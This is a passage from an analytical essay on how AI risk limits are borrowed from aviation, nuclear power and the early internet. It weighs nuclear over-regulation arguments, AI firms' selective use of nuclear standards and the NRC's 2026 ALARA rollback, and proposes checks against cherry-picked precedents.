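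Axios compared AI to an airliner in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post drew over 110 million views. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a 1 in 10 chance of ending in catastrophe. Most people would get off the plane, but they would be thinking of the risk on their own flight, whereas Hubinger's 10% estimate covered a decade.

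A 10% chance per decade of an airliner crashing anywhere in the world would be far better than aviation's record has ever been. Even if every airliner met the FAA's limit for one type of catastrophic failure, there would be about an even chance of such a failure somewhere in the world each decade. The Boeing comparison is alarming because readers picture themselves on board, unable to get off. Russell makes this explicit in the interview with Whitworth, where he describes the whole world boarding an untested aircraft that will take off and never land, so it has to work perfectly forever. The argument depends on scale, irreversibility and involuntary exposure, and it would be just as strong if Boeing's standards were lax.

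Other advocates of strict rules compare AI to another hazard without borrowing a numerical risk limit from it. In October 2026, a former safety lead at OpenAI called for regulating AI like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before releases (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

### The case for loose limits

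People who want looser limits on AI also cite nuclear power, but as a warning. They argue that:

1. Reactors kill far fewer people than coal for the same amount of electricity.
2. Exaggerated fears led regulators to impose such costly rules that utilities stopped building reactors.
3. Utilities burned coal instead, and its pollution killed many more people than reactor accidents would have.
4. Strict limits on AI would likewise prevent visible accidents at the cost of many more deaths that nobody would trace to the rules.

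In his 2023 essay *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen described the failure to deploy civilian nuclear power on a large scale as perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society had made in his lifetime. He also argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths.

The first claim is sound. American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors. If 100 large reactors had run all year in place of coal, they would have prevented about 900 to 17,500 deaths a year, based on the NRC advisory committee's 1980 estimate of deaths from coal. Over 40 years, that is 35,000 to 700,000 deaths, compared with up to 4,000 from Chernobyl. The true number is probably well below the top of this range, because power stations became cleaner and gas would have replaced some of the coal anyway.

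The second claim is only partly right, because reactor orders collapsed before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. American utilities completed none of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis, but then grew less than half as fast, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had planned.

Interest rates also rose steeply. A dollar borrowed at the start of a ten-year project grows to a debt of $1.63 by the end at 5% interest, and $3.11 at 12%. The higher rates hurt reactors more than gas plants, which take only a few years to build.

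Regulators made these problems worse by issuing new rules while plants were under construction, which sometimes forced crews to tear out finished work. A year's delay costs much more when interest rates are high, so we can't neatly divide the blame between regulators and banks.

A numerical risk limit can't have caused the collapse, however much of the blame regulators deserve, because the NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, eight years after the last of these orders. France, whose limit on reactor failure is now ten times stricter than the American one, built more than 50 reactors by having a single state-owned utility repeat a few designs. The nuclear example is therefore a good argument against changing rules halfway through a project, but a poor one against a strict, fixed limit.

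The argument also relies on hindsight. Western reactors have a good safety record partly because regulators demanded containment buildings and backup systems. The Chernobyl reactor had no full containment building. Nobody can tell from the record of strictly regulated plants how many people loosely regulated ones would have killed.

Besides electricity, advocates of loose limits favour the early internet as a precedent. In 1996 Congress protected websites from most liability for what their users posted. The next year the Clinton administration published a policy on electronic commerce under which businesses would lead and governments would avoid undue restrictions. The internet then spread to most of the world, and American companies came to dominate it.

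Light regulation may well have helped the internet, but American regulators had also intervened earlier to make the telephone monopoly let customers attach their own equipment. Home modems would have been much harder to introduce otherwise. More importantly, a faulty website in 1997 could not start a pandemic, and its owner could switch it off. The internet is a reasonable precedent for AI products whose failures are small and reversible, but it offers little guidance on how much catastrophic risk to accept, because nobody thought it posed any.

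Supporters of loose rules also tend to leave out technologies that turned out badly. In 1926 an American government committee found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol. The last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021, after lead had damaged the health of millions of people. Asbestos and thalidomide also spread under light rules. A reference class of "technologies that regulators initially left alone" has to include these as well as the internet.

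### AI companies and nuclear standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies of borrowing selectively from nuclear history. They say companies compare AI's dangers with those of the nuclear age, but cite an arms race with China as a reason to deploy AI quickly. They reject the idea that competition justifies abandoning risk standards, because American engineers developed their methods of risk analysis during an actual nuclear arms race.

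Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that Sam Altman has suggested a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, but OpenAI's own policies set no limit on the probability of a catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West object to "safety revisionism", in which AI developers adopt engineering terms such as "safety case" and change their meaning. Because AI developers have no agreed standard to meet, their safety cases can show much less than a reactor operator's.

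Some advocates want AI in weapons and critical infrastructure to meet the risk limits that already apply to those systems. They also reject average human performance as a standard, because AI fails differently from people and less predictably. This proposal is strongest where AI takes over part of a system that already has a limit. For a general-purpose model, someone would still have to choose which limit applies.

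Khlaaf and Myers West quote Chauncey Starr's proposals for reactors as an example of the older approach. Starr's design target was a risk of 1 in 100 million per person per year, and his upper bound was 10,000 times looser, so even one expert's nuclear standard covers a wide range. The design target happens to equal Russell's limit. If an event that kills everyone has a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million, each person's yearly risk from it is the same, so someone who cared only about individual risk could get Russell's limit from Starr's target without making it any stricter for extinction.

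Khlaaf and Myers West would probably not welcome that use of Starr, because they consider existential risk from AI speculative and a distraction from present dangers. They also draw on only part of nuclear history, accepting nuclear power as a model for safety engineering but rejecting comparisons between AI and the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because AI is not itself a weapon. This choice is defensible because it rests on a stated difference.

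American safety limits came less from broad democratic deliberation than advocates say. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) held workshops and invited comments, but its unelected commissioners made the final decision, and experts chose aviation's one-in-a-billion standard. Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should only measure risks, yet he recommended limits himself. More importantly, the NRC could ignore his advice, whereas an AI developer that sets its own risk tolerance is both adviser and decision-maker.

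### Changes to American nuclear rules

The United States is loosening part of the nuclear standard, which advocates on every side treat as fixed. The May 2025 executive order that directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations also directed it to "adopt science-based radiation limits". In July 2026 the agency formally proposed to drop ALARA, the duty to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable. The proposal would keep the existing maximum doses and add a "graded approach", with stricter precautions for workers whose doses came close to the maximum (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA.

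The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the agency was removing ambiguity, not lowering its standards. But Pappas (2026) wrote in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people living near nuclear sites could receive higher doses than they do now. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* that the agency was still preparing the change in late August.

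ALARA can keep risk far below what the legal dose limit allows. The American limit for a member of the public is 1 millisievert of radiation a year. On the usual assumption that each sievert adds about 5 percentage points to the risk of fatal cancer, each year at the limit adds a risk of 1 in 20,000. If ALARA kept a neighbour's dose at a hundredth of the limit, the added risk would be 1 in 2 million. Without ALARA, the operator could legally let that dose rise a hundredfold, although the NRC doesn't expect this to happen.

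AI is one of the reasons for the change. Guerra and Khlaaf, in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that AI companies' demand for electricity has put unprecedented pressure on nuclear regulators. They say companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028, while a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and usually takes 10 to 20 years to develop. They also object that AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms that would supply them, and that people living near reactors could be exposed to more radiation without any clear benefit.

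McDermott likewise connects the reforms to electricity demand from data centres. But demand from AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because critics of ALARA complained long before the AI boom that it had no clear stopping point. An operator who found a cheaper way to run a plant could always be told to spend the savings on reducing doses further. Guerra and Khlaaf's own dates also suggest that looser rules will do little to supply the power AI companies want by 2028.

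If they are even partly right, the nuclear standard has become a less independent precedent. AI companies could help to loosen the rules for reactors and then offer to meet "nuclear standards". A regulator could guard against this by asking why a precedent changed. New evidence that low doses of radiation are harmless would be a good reason to use the looser rule. A shortage of electricity for data centres might justify accepting more risk from reactors, but it is not a reason to accept more risk from AI.

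### Checks against selective choice

Medical researchers often have to register the outcome they will measure before a trial begins, so that they can't search the results for a flattering one. People who borrow risk limits could adopt similar checks:

1. Name the features that decide the comparison before looking at any limits.
2. Apply those features to precedents that hurt one's own case.
3. Report every plausible reference class.
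4. Show how far the answer moves between them.

A long list of similarities is not enough to show that a hazard is a good precedent for setting AI risk limits. Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities between AI and nuclear weapons and ten differences. Several of the differences, such as private companies' leading role in AI and its falling cost, have little bearing on a risk limit.

Suppose Russell named scale, irreversibility and involuntary exposure as the deciding features. Asteroids match AI on all three, but so do other threats to humanity's survival. The table sets the Metaculus estimate, about 1 in 2,400 per year, against four of them. The first row uses the "asteroid test" that Kent described, and the others use the estimates by Ord in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*

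| Existing risk used as the limit | Yearly limit | How far AI exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, as in the asteroid test | 1 in 1 billion | 410,000 times |
| Asteroids | 1 in 100 million | 41,000 times |
| All natural risks | 1 in 1 million | 410 times |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 100,000 | 41 times |

The limit varies by a factor of 10,000, so Russell's exact number is weakly supported. His conclusion that the risk is too high is much better supported, because the Metaculus estimate exceeds even the loosest limit. An AI risk estimate of 1 in 10 million per year would instead exceed the asteroid limits but meet the other two.

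Russell does worse on the second check. His comparison leaves out benefits, and asteroids have none. No one has accepted the risk from asteroids or nuclear war the way a regulator accepts the risk from a reactor. Governments search for asteroids and sign arms treaties to reduce those risks. Russell would also have to discuss nuclear power as a case in which caution may have killed more people than accidents did.

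The argument from nuclear over-regulation depends on a different feature, the number of lives a technology would save by replacing something more dangerous. The highest estimate for the cancelled reactors was 17,500 lives a year. Dividing this by 8 billion gives the yearly risk of extinction that would cancel out the benefit, about 1 in 460,000. If AI saved as many lives as those reactors might have, the Metaculus estimate would still be about 190 times this break-even risk.

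AI might save many more lives than that. On the Metaculus estimate, it would break even if it prevented about 3.3 million deaths a year, roughly 5% of all deaths worldwide. An optimist about medical research could find this plausible. On Hubinger's estimate, it would have to prevent more than 80 million deaths a year, more than currently occur. Counting future generations would raise both figures.

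The loose argument therefore depends on forecasts of AI's benefits and dangers, which advocates can't get from the history of nuclear power. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses no precedents and asks what probability of doom a well-meaning planner would accept for faster economic growth. To answer, an advocate must at least state how large they expect the benefit to be.

The first check is the easiest to evade, because advocates who have followed the debate already know that aviation has a strict limit and the early internet had none, so they can choose features that favor the result they want. A regulator could ask each side to nominate precedents and require both to compare AI with all of them. Russell would then have to account for the cancelled reactors, and Andreessen for leaded petrol.
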